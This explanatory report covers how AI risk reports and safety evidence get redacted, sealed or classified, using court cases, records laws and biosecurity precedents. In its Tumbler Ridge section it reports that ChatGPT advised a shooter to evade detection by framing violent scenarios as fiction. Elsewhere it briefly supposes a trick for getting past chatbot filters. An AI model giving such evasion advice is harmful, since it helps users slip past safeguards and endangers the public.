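Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. It promises to investigate reports, protect the staff who make them from retaliation, and tell the board every quarter about all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly but may choose whether to tell the public.

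A secret redaction would clearly breach the policy's promise to disclose each one. Employees would find it harder to report an excessive redaction as a breach, because the policy sets so few limits on redaction that they would be disputing a judgment call.

The complaint might also go to the people who made the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive approve each risk report, and the officer also receives complaints. Staff can instead go to an executive who does not report to the officer, but that executive may well report to the chief executive. Anthropic guarantees delivery to a board member only for complaints about the officer's conduct. It could easily extend this guarantee to complaints about redactions.

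The voluntary policy does not necessarily give employees a legal claim either. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. If its redaction promise appears only in the voluntary policy, breaking the promise may not violate SB 53, and the law may not protect an employee who reports the breach to the state.

Anthropic rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the terms exist. This addresses both complaints about OpenAI's agreements, although confidential facts must still be kept confidential. A company's conduct can also undermine its written policy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement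 agreement. The Institute also urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise whistleblower policies.

### The bird flu papers

Whistleblower laws offer little help to a scientist who wants to publish research that others consider too dangerous, because there may be no misconduct to report, only a disagreement about the risk. In the best-known case, the scientists were able to publish.

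In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. The teams' two papers described mutations that might let it spread more easily between people.

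The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. On December 20, 2011, the government announced that the board had unanimously advised publishing the general conclusions but withholding the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had relied mainly on the manuscripts and what scientists knew about H5N1 in people. Its advice was not binding, but the journals *Science* and *Nature* delayed publication.

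Both teams objected, as did many other flu researchers. They argued that health agencies needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. They saw no practical way to set up a system in time for sharing the details only with people who needed them.

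The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, reversing its advice after just over three months. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22, about six months after the original announcement.

By March, Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it. The board had also heard more about how the findings could help disease surveillance. The government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research, but it still had no system for sharing the details selectively.

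Fouchier's clarification suggests that the first decision was excessive, because it means that the board had partly misunderstood the danger. A conversation with him in the autumn might have prevented the misunderstanding. The lack of a sharing system is not evidence of excess, because it has nothing to do with the danger. It left the board choosing between publishing everything and withholding the details from nearly everyone, including people who could use them to protect the public.

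The board's caution was still reasonable in December. It was deciding on an irreversible step based on an unclear manuscript, with a possible pandemic at stake, and it used the delay to learn more. Waiting would have done serious harm only if a similar strain had started spreading in those few months.

Not everyone agreed that the danger had passed. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. Many of the flu specialists who argued for openness also had a professional interest in the research. The board's reversal does not prove that its original position was wrong.

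### GPT-2

OpenAI made a similar decision about its language model GPT-2, but without an outside board. On February 14, 2019, it published a paper about the model and released a version less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online.

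The evidence of danger was mostly the fluency of the model's writing and OpenAI's own judgment about how people might misuse it. Many academics objected that they could not check the company's claims without the model. Some suspected that the talk of danger was good publicity. Others argued that withholding the model would achieve little, because any capable group could build its own.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2, and estimated that the computing to build it had cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the full model on November 5, nearly nine months after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

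In the research behind that decision, OpenAI's partners found that readers considered text from the largest model slightly more credible than text from the smaller ones, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. No misuse of the smaller versions had been observed, but this could not prove that the largest was safe.

OpenAI's caution was easier to defend in February than in October, because few people in February had experience of a program that could write several coherent paragraphs on demand, and OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy publicly again within six months. Releasing the model in stages also let OpenAI look for misuse of one version before releasing the next. A laboratory cannot release a method for making a virus in stages like this, since part of the method may be useless and the complete method cannot be recalled once it is released.

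Once the Brown graduates had released their model, anyone could download a copy of what OpenAI was withholding to protect the public. OpenAI could argue that the copy was less well known and perhaps not quite as good. That might justify a short delay while it finished its research, but the case for secrecy was much weaker for the last ten weeks or so that it withheld the model.

Fouchier and Kawaoka knew exactly what the board wanted to withhold and could explain why it was less dangerous than it looked. The Brown graduates could rebuild what OpenAI had kept back. Readers of a company's redacted risk report usually can't do either, which makes the redactions harder for them to challenge.

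### How researchers decide now

Researchers have since made progress on selective sharing. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists published a study in *Science* showing that AI protein-design tools could redesign known toxins so that DNA suppliers' software often failed to recognise them when screening orders. The team worked with suppliers to improve the software before publishing.

The researchers entrusted the sensitive data and code to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard and considers requests from scientists, who must explain who they are and why they want it. Nobody could set up a system like this in time for the bird flu papers. The nonprofit can also declassify material when that becomes appropriate. Microsoft's public description includes no fixed date for considering declassification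 and no appeal for scientists whose requests fail.

The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers come closer to setting a review date, but the time limit they suggest is for vulnerabilities, and much of the most sensitive biological information has no equivalent of a software fix. Neither the tiers nor the STREAM reporting standard gives readers who disagree a way to appeal.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no expiry date for redactions made on public-safety grounds. Each new risk report would be a convenient time to reconsider earlier redactions, and Anthropic could publish a short list showing which it had lifted and which it still considered necessary.

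Biosecurity offers a precedent for appeals. After the bird flu dispute, the US government adopted a policy in 2014 for federally funded research that others could misuse, covering 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It required universities to let scientists appeal internally against decisions that their work fell into this category, and to review each risk management plan at least once a year. A new federal policy replaced it in 2025.

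The university heard that appeal, and only the scientist who did the research could bring it, so a health agency that wanted the withheld details could not use it. Such a reader would need a different procedure, in which a reviewer who had no part in the original decision could read the full text and question both sides about it. The bird flu board's second review took three months, so a three-month deadline seems realistic even for a hard case.

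## Court filings and public-records requests

Courts already provide a partial check on over-designation, because a judge who had no part in withholding a document can read the full text, question both sides and order its release. An outsider can get a company's documents in front of a judge by suing the company, or by requesting a copy from a government body that holds one and appealing if it refuses.

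### Secrets shared with an opponent

During discovery, an early stage of a lawsuit, each side must give the other the documents that bear on the dispute. The two sides usually agree on a protective order, which limits who may see anything marked confidential. Many suits against AI companies are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The court's *Model Stipulated Protective Order* (2022) gives the parties a standard text to start from.

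Under the model order, a company may mark only the parts of a document that qualify for protection. The order forbids "mass, indiscriminate, or routinized" marking, and a clearly unjustified label can bring sanctions. A company that notices a mistaken label must promptly withdraw it.

Suppose an AI company hands over a forty-page safety test report with "CONFIDENTIAL" on every page. On March 1, its opponent in the lawsuit sends written notice of each label it disputes, with reasons. Lawyers for the two sides must start discussing the dispute by March 15, in person or by phone, not by letter or email. If they can't agree, the company has until March 22, 21 days after the notice, to ask the judge to keep the labels. If both sides decide on March 5 that they won't reach agreement, the deadline moves up to March 19, 14 days after that decision.

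A company that misses the deadline automatically loses the disputed labels. If it files in time, it must persuade the judge that each label is justified, and the pages stay confidential until the judge rules. State AI laws set the opposite default. Under California's SB 53, a developer that does nothing keeps its redaction unless the attorney general brings a case.

The procedure's weakness is that the opponent wants to win the lawsuit, not inform the public. It can already read the report, so it will pay lawyers to fight a label only if the label gets in its way. As worded, the model order also lets people outside the lawsuit challenge a label, but a researcher who has never seen the report can hardly explain what is wrong with its markings.

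The duty of confidentiality also continues after the case ends, until the company or a court lifts it. Within 60 days of the case ending, each side must return or destroy the other's confidential documents, although its lawyers may keep archive copies of court papers and their own work.

Keeping material secret between the parties has the benefit of making judges more willing to order companies to hand it over. In the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to give newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she relied partly on the protective order in rejecting OpenAI's argument about its users' privacy. Without the protective order, the newspapers might have received much less.

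### What it takes to seal a court record

Court files are public by default. If a party attaches a confidential document to a filing, someone must ask the judge to seal it, meaning to keep all or part of it out of the public file. Sealing a document requires a stronger reason than labeling it confidential does, because the public has a right to know why a court rules for one side or the other.

The Northern California court set out its rules for sealing filings in its *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over the use of their books to train Claude. A party needs "compelling reasons" to seal a filing that is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case, and "good cause" to seal anything else. The party must list every passage it wants to hide and, for each one, identify the interest at stake and the injury publication would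 cause, and explain why a smaller redaction would not be enough.

A confidentiality label from discovery does not count as a reason to seal a court filing. Tigar (2026), in *Standing Order Governing Administrative Motions to File Materials Under Seal*, a judge's instructions to lawyers in his own cases, adds that an unexplained reference to "competitive harm" is almost always insufficient. Under another standing order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022), which quotes an appeals court ruling, neither embarrassment nor the risk of further lawsuits is enough.

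The party filing a document often does not want to seal it. OpenAI (2024) asked to seal parts of a filing in the New York litigation because the plaintiff had marked the material confidential, but said it did not want to seal any of it. The plaintiff then had five business days to justify sealing. In Northern California, the party that marked the material confidential has seven days to do so, according to the court's *Order Denying Administrative Motion* in a case against Apple.

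Courts could use these rules to help decide when a redaction is "necessary" under SB 53. A judge could reasonably borrow the sealing test and ask the developer why redacting less would not have worked.

### Kadrey v. Meta

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another group of authors sued Meta over books it had used to train its models. When they asked to amend their complaint, Meta asked to redact large parts of both sides' briefs. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in his *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (January 8, 2025), calling the request "preposterous". He found nothing in the briefs that needed sealing, except possibly one document title in a footnote.

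Chhabria concluded that Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. His evidence was a passage Meta wanted to redact, in which an employee had written that press coverage of the company using a dataset it knew to be pirated "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". Someone who saw only the redacted brief could not have discovered this motive.

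The judge gave the parties until the end of the day to file unredacted briefs. If Meta still wanted to hide the document title, it had to file a detailed sworn explanation of how the title would help a competitor. It could also submit a narrower request to seal the other papers, mainly exhibits and the proposed complaint, by January 13. If that request was again unreasonably broad, he would unseal everything.

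That threat is a strong penalty for over-designation. A company that asks for too much protection risks losing it for its real secrets as well as its weak claims, and it is quite likely to get caught because a judge reads the request. But a company could also lose protection for a secret that deserved it because its lawyer was careless. Giving Meta one chance to correct its request was a sensible way to reduce that danger.

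The next day, the magistrate judge handling discovery made the same complaint about a different document. Hixson (2025), in *Order re Request for Redactions*, worried that Meta's proposed redactions to one of his own orders were "excessive or entirely unwarranted", and told the company to narrow or drop them. Meta (2025) filed a new sealing request on January 14.

In March, Judge Chhabria ordered the lawyers in Kadrey v. Meta to meet within two business days of each major brief to decide what, if anything, should stay hidden, and to file a new version within three more. *Judge Chhabria tells parties in Kadrey v. Meta to not over-seal briefs* (2025), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that he also warned of sanctions. On April 29, Chhabria (2025) was still rejecting redactions in briefs from both sides, including one that nobody appeared to have tried to justify.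 He let the parties hide the names of some of the organisations involved.

### Anthropic's redactions, passage by passage

*Bartz v. Anthropic* gives a better idea of how often a judge disagrees with a company, because the court ruled on each passage separately. Both sides had started by sealing so much that the court called it an "epidemic of oversealing". The judge rejected every pending request, but the parties persuaded him to let them submit narrower ones.

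Even after that, the court rejected nine of the eleven redactions Anthropic wanted in its opening brief on whether its use of the books was legal. It accepted one in full and one in part. Anthropic also asked to redact ten passages or groups of passages in the detailed statements of two of its employees. The court accepted seven of those redactions in full and two in part, and rejected one.

The difference is mostly in the level of detail. The brief gave overall figures, such as how much text Anthropic had used for training and what its computing had cost. The court thought readers needed these figures to follow the argument, and that the figures were too old to help a rival much. The employees' statements broke the figures down by source and price, and that breakdown would have been more useful to competitors than the totals were, while adding less to readers' understanding.

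METR, by contrast, found none of Anthropic's five redactions in a 2026 risk report wholly unjustified. The two results are compatible, because the court weighed each secret against its importance to the lawsuit and could order the release of commercially sensitive material. The court material also concerned training data rather than safety. But Anthropic asked for much more secrecy than the judge would allow, even on its second attempt, so METR's finding is weak evidence about what Anthropic does elsewhere.

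Several of the court's compromises would work well in a risk report. For some figures, it let Anthropic hide the digits but not the units. If the original had read "7 million books", the public would see only that the company had bought millions of books. In a chart of training sources, the court released the shares for books and academic writing, which mattered to the case, and hid most of the rest.

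The court also treated the age of information as a reason to release it. It rejected many of the redactions in a strategy memo more than two years old, noting that the AI industry prides itself on its speed. It was not convinced that rough figures more than a year old needed protection. Developers' redactions for public safety may need to last longer, but few of their commercial redactions should.

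### Safety evidence in court

The most important ruling on safety material so far came on December 3, 2026, in litigation over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old had killed eight people that February. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content but had not told the police, and the shooter had opened a second account. Victims' families, the province and a school district sued OpenAI in California, and the company tried to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed.

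Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the parties to make most of the material public by December 8. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she rejected three arguments for sealing, which were based on a Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, the police took no position, and the provincial government opposed sealing. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the communications law applied to ChatGPT.

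She did allow redactions of instructions for making weapons and of at least one name, which is a good example of a narrow designation. The instructions would be dangerous in anyone's hands and add little to the public's understanding, whereas the rest of the conversations show how ChatGPT responded to a user who claimed to be a minor with mental health problems. A developer could leave this kind of evidence out of a risk report.

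Some of the material may still help people evade safeguards. Global News describes a September report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to avoid detection by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. OpenAI could fairly have argued, on security grounds, for hiding such advice until it fixed the weakness, but the advice was already in print by December.

In another case, OpenAI asked Wang to seal parts of filings on the vague claim that they contained "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats". She refused in July 2025 and also denied the newspapers' own request for secrecy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

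#### What a lawsuit leaves out

A lawsuit brings out only what matters to the legal claims. In Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, the Northern California court denied most of two sealing requests in its *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), letting Musk redact only one sentence. But it also stopped OpenAI's witnesses from describing a law firm's investigation into the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, because their testimony would have required a small trial about the investigation itself. This was fair to the jury, but the public did not learn from the ruling what the investigators found.

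Settlements remove even more from public view. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed to settle that case and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas. A settlement can be the best result for a grieving family, but it also means there will be no trial at which internal safety documents might come out. Under an order like the Northern California model, the family's lawyers would also have to return or destroy most of what they had received.

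Outsiders can sometimes get court records unsealed when the parties no longer care about keeping them secret. A law clinic at New York University asked a Georgia state court to unseal records in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case about a false statement by ChatGPT. Neither side opposed the request, and Cason (2025) granted it in *Order Unsealing Records* because nobody had shown a harm to privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest. The records had been sealed since November 2024, so the public could not read them for about five months.

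### Asking the US government

A researcher who has no grounds to sue a developer can still ask a government for records it holds. The US Freedom of Information Act lets almost anyone request records from a federal agency. It covers the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, but not the companies that develop them.

Suppose a developer lends CAISI an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, and a researcher later requests the test report. CAISI has 20 working days to decide, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances, though agencies often miss these deadlines. If it refuses, it will most likely cite Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company.

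For decades, most courts decided whether commercial information was confidential by asking whether its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper requested data on how much food-stamp money each shop received. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether that promise is required.

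The ruling makes over-designation easier, because a company can support its claim by showing that it always keeps such information secret. A developer that never publishes test details would have a stronger case than one that usually does. Three justices would have kept a requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's interests.

A 2016 amendment partly restores that requirement. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The amendment did not apply to the newspaper's 2011 request. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in *Seife v. FDA*, a case about drug trial records, that the relevant harm is to the company's commercial or financial interests.

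The researcher can also argue that CAISI's scores were not information "obtained from" the developer. The developer supplied the model and its technical description, but CAISI ran the tests. In 2010, an appeals court used similar reasoning to reject the Federal Reserve's attempt to withhold details of its own emergency loans to banks. CAISI could reply that a score reveals what the developer's confidential model can do, an argument that is stronger before the model goes on sale. Even if CAISI withholds the secret parts, it must release any others that it can reasonably separate from them.

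If CAISI is inclined to release the report, the company normally gets a chance to object first. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify companies before releasing information that might cause them competitive harm, and to explain any decision to overrule their objections. The company can then sue to stop the release, which is called a reverse-FOIA case. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in *Chrysler v. Brown* in 1979, under general administrative law rather than the Freedom of Information Act.

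If CAISI refuses, the researcher can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge considers the question afresh, and the agency has to justify withholding the record. Both rules favour the researcher in principle, but the newspaper in *Argus Leader* fought for eight years and lost.

#### Classified records

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Here too, a judge may decide afresh whether the exemption applies and read the document in private. But judges give "substantial weight" to an official's sworn explanation and usually accept it if it is specific and plausible, unless other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. An agency may also refuse to say whether a record exists if the answer would itself be classified.

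Judges have good reason to be cautious, because a harmless-looking detail may reveal a source when combined with other facts. But officials can easily write a plausible explanation, even for a document that was classified out of habit. Judges could test an official's account by checking a few documents at random instead of reviewing thousands of pages. The executive branch also has its own process for appealing classification.

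### The British and European routes

In Britain, the researcher would send the same request to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the AI Security Institute. Anyone in the world can apply. The department normally has 20 working days to reply and can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600.

British law gives less weight to a company's habits of secrecy. Under section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a department can withhold a trade secret, or information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Hattingh wants a similar exception in American AI laws. A British department can often avoid this balancing test, however, by relying on section 41, which protects information that someone else supplied in confidence. Section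 41 applies only if release would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on, so the public interest still matters, but the researcher starts from a weaker position.

National security information normally requires the same balancing of interests, but information that came from, or relates to, GCHQ or another listed security body does not. This exception could matter a great deal for tests of hacking ability.

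If a department refuses a request, the researcher first asks it for an internal review, which should usually take 20 working days and no more than 40. The researcher can then complain for free to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal, which can reconsider the facts and read the disputed text in private. Most researchers could follow this route without a lawyer.

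The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, so requests to it fall under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents. EU citizens and residents have a right to apply. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can usually take 15 more. If it refuses, the applicant has 15 working days to make a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission to reconsider on the same timetable.

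The Commission must release commercially sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest, but courts usually expect the applicant to show one. This exception does not apply to documents whose release would undermine public security or defence. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office nearly complete model reports, so the Office holds the documents researchers would most like to see. If someone requests them, the Commission could argue that Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to keep much of this material confidential.

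After a second refusal, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court. Complaining to the Ombudsman is free, and she can inspect the documents, but her recommendations aren't binding. The court can annul the refusal, and the Commission then has to decide again. The applicant needs a lawyer to go to court and may have to pay the Commission's costs if they lose.

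### Time, cost and access

| Route | Who can use it | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a confidentiality label in a lawsuit | In practice, the company's opponent | Up to 21 days for the company to defend the label, then a wait for the judge | Lawyers' fees |
| Request to unseal a US court record | Anyone who knows that the sealed record exists | No fixed limit | Lawyers' fees, unless a clinic helps |
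| US records request | Almost anyone | 20 working days for an answer and 20 for an appeal, then possibly years in court | Small or no fees until court |
| UK records request | Anyone | 20 working days for an answer and usually 20 for a review, then often months | Free in most cases, including the tribunal |
| EU records request | EU citizens and residents | Up to 30 working days at each of two stages, then often years in court | Free until court |

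Britain's public-records process is the best route for an individual researcher because it is cheap and leads to an independent decision-maker who can order disclosure. Lawsuits give access to much more of a company's files, but they usually start only after someone has suffered a loss. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public had to wait almost ten months after the shooting.

The main objection to stronger records laws is that much government testing of AI models depends on companies' cooperation. If a request could expose everything a developer had shared with CAISI, the developer might share less or stop taking part, and both the government and the public would know less. This is a good reason to protect technical descriptions and unreleased models, but a weaker reason to withhold the government's own score for a model already on sale.

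Researchers can make their requests harder to refuse by narrowing them. A request for "all documents" about a model is likely to lead to a long search and a broad refusal. If the researcher asks only for the name of each test, the number of questions and the final score, the agency has to explain why those particular facts are secret, and the company will find it harder to show that releasing them would harm it.

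## How government secrecy rules reach AI safety work

An agency can refuse even a narrow request for a test's name, length and score if those facts are classified. Two other federal labels can cover AI safety material. Restricted Data covers nuclear weapons information, and controlled unclassified information (CUI) covers sensitive government information that is not classified.

### What officials can classify

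US classification rests mainly on a presidential order, not a statute. President Obama issued that order, *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information*, in 2009, and the government's Information Security Oversight Office publishes it. No public order appears to have replaced it by December 2026, though any president could do so.

The order sets four conditions for an original classification decision. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The labels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret correspond to three degrees of damage, from ordinary to exceptionally grave.

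Dangerous-capability tests fit easily into the categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

The condition about government control protects most private research from classification. If a developer tests its own model for hacking ability, with its own staff and questions, an official cannot classify the result just because it is alarming. The official probably can classify it if the developer runs the test for an agency under a contract. If a contractor without classification authority thinks a finding should be classified, it must protect the finding and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

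Officials doing derivative classification often follow a guide that lists what to mark and at what level. A guide for a hacking test might make the test's existence unclassified, the model's score Secret and the individual tasks Top Secret. An analyst who mentions the score in a memo then marks that paragraph Secret without considering whether the score is dangerous. A mistake in a guide can therefore do more harm than many mistakes in marking individual documents. To guard against this, the order requires a responsible official to approve each guide personally and agencies to review their guides periodically.

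The order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency therefore cannot classify a test result merely to protect one developer's lead over another, although it might withhold the result as confidential business information.

The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". There is a good case that this protects a study of why some training methods produce deceptive models, but almost none that it protects a test of whether a model can attack a power grid. As officials increasingly treat advanced AI as a security matter, more research will look "clearly related" to national security, so the protection could shrink even if the wording stays the same.

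### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information without requiring an official to classify it first. It defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, on the government's reading, the restriction applies from the moment the information exists, whoever produced it.

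The best-known test of that reading came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication with a preliminary injunction.

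While the magazine appealed, a researcher found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

No appeals court ever decided whether the government can restrict information that a private person worked out independently. The judge's caution was reasonable, but the secret was already less well protected than the government believed. The injunction mostly delayed the one author who had told the government what he planned to publish.

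AI makes the unanswered question more pressing. Suppose a model combines public physics papers into a workable nuclear weapon design that nobody at the company has seen before. On the government's reading, the design could be Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it. The company would also struggle to evaluate the design, because a tester would need to know which parts are correct, and that knowledge is itself secret.

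This is a strong reason to let government specialists test AI models for nuclear risks. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, had been assessing its models since April 2024. The company said they had together built a filter that separated dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

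It is sensible to publish the filter's accuracy but withhold the most sensitive details of what it looks for, because those details could help someone evade the filter or confirm a guess about weapon design. But an outsider without a clearance cannot check whether the test conversations were hard enough to make 96% accuracy impressive.

Restricted Data has no automatic expiry date and stays restricted until the government declassifies it. This rule is easier to defend for weapon designs than for most secrets because old designs still work.

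### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is much more ordinary material than classified information. Under a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002, an agency may apply the CUI label only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits special handling of that kind of information. The National Archives keeps a public list of the categories, which include proprietary business information and vulnerabilities in information systems.

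An agency that receives a developer's confidential description of an unreleased model would probably mark it as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The marking determines how staff must store the document and who may see it. If the agency sends its own sensitive test data to the developer, the developer may have to follow those handling rules too. But information that a company produces for itself and keeps in its own systems is not CUI.

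The CUI label does not exempt a document from the Freedom of Information Act. To withhold a requested document, an official must still find an exemption that applies, so a researcher may be able to obtain a document even if its cover page says "CUI". Agencies should remove the label once the information no longer needs protection, but the regulation sets no general expiry date. A test report could therefore stay marked for years because nobody looked at it again.

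### How AI tests enter the system

Government secrecy rules reach AI safety work most directly through joint testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the agreements let evaluators from several agencies test models before release and allow testing in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that the agreements build on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

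CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. That total does not show how many were classified, and permission to test in a classified environment does not make every result secret.

The government has also become less open about the arrangement. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by June 2. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

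A company's own documents can become classified if they include classified threat data. Suppose an intelligence agency tells a developer's cleared staff that a foreign group is using a particular trick to get past chatbot filters. The developer tests its model against the trick, and the filter fails. A report that describes the trick repeats classified information, so that part of the report is classified too.

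The developer could still publish a finding from its own earlier test if the test did not rely on anything from the briefing. But it might struggle to prove which employees knew what, and when, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise it to say nothing. A briefing meant to improve a company's safeguards can therefore make the company less willing to discuss them.

Classification also weakens outside review. Anthropic's policy allows the company to hide text from a reviewer when the law requires it, so a reviewer without the right clearance could not read the classified part of a risk report or judge whether the redaction was justified or material.

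Government contracts can also impose secrecy on AI companies, through clauses that could override SB 53's duties to publish. Contracts can also require companies to follow new federal policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the government to turn its June 2026 principles on military and intelligence AI into contract requirements, according to its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

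#### From the 2024 memorandum to its replacement

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assigned unclassified and classified work to different agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was to lead voluntary unclassified testing for most risks. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The Energy Department was to build facilities for testing models for nuclear risks, including tests that used Restricted Data, and several agencies were to plan classified chemical and biological evaluations. A classified annex covered other matters, including adversaries' use of AI.

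The memorandum also identified a new problem for declassification, because AI systems had proved able to extract insights from redacted and anonymised data. A model that can compare a redacted document with thousands of others may be able to infer what a human reader could not. This is a fair reason to check redactions more carefully, but it could also become an excuse to release nothing.

President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required a new classified annex within 90 days, by September 3. It also directed agencies to develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include shared threat intelligence and joint red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification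 levels" for review before any publication.

The new memorandum does not repeat the 2024 memorandum's instruction that Commerce lead unclassified testing. This did not end public testing, because CAISI's agreements with developers are separate, but the 2024 memorandum no longer guarantees it. Rescinding the 2024 memorandum also did not declassify anything agencies had produced under it.

### The secret hacking benchmark

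President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the closest thing to a 2026 rule on classifying evaluations of frontier AI (the most capable models). It requires a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

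Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or classify tests that developers run for themselves.

The main reason for a secret benchmark, given in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), is that adversaries could otherwise work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Another good reason is that if developers could train on the questions, a high score might show only that a model had seen the answers.

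Neither reason justifies hiding everything. Hickok worries that a developer's own staff and the security professionals who protect critical infrastructure may not learn the test results if they lack clearances. For example, if a test finds that a model can break into hospital networks, the people who most need the warning may be unlikely to have clearances.

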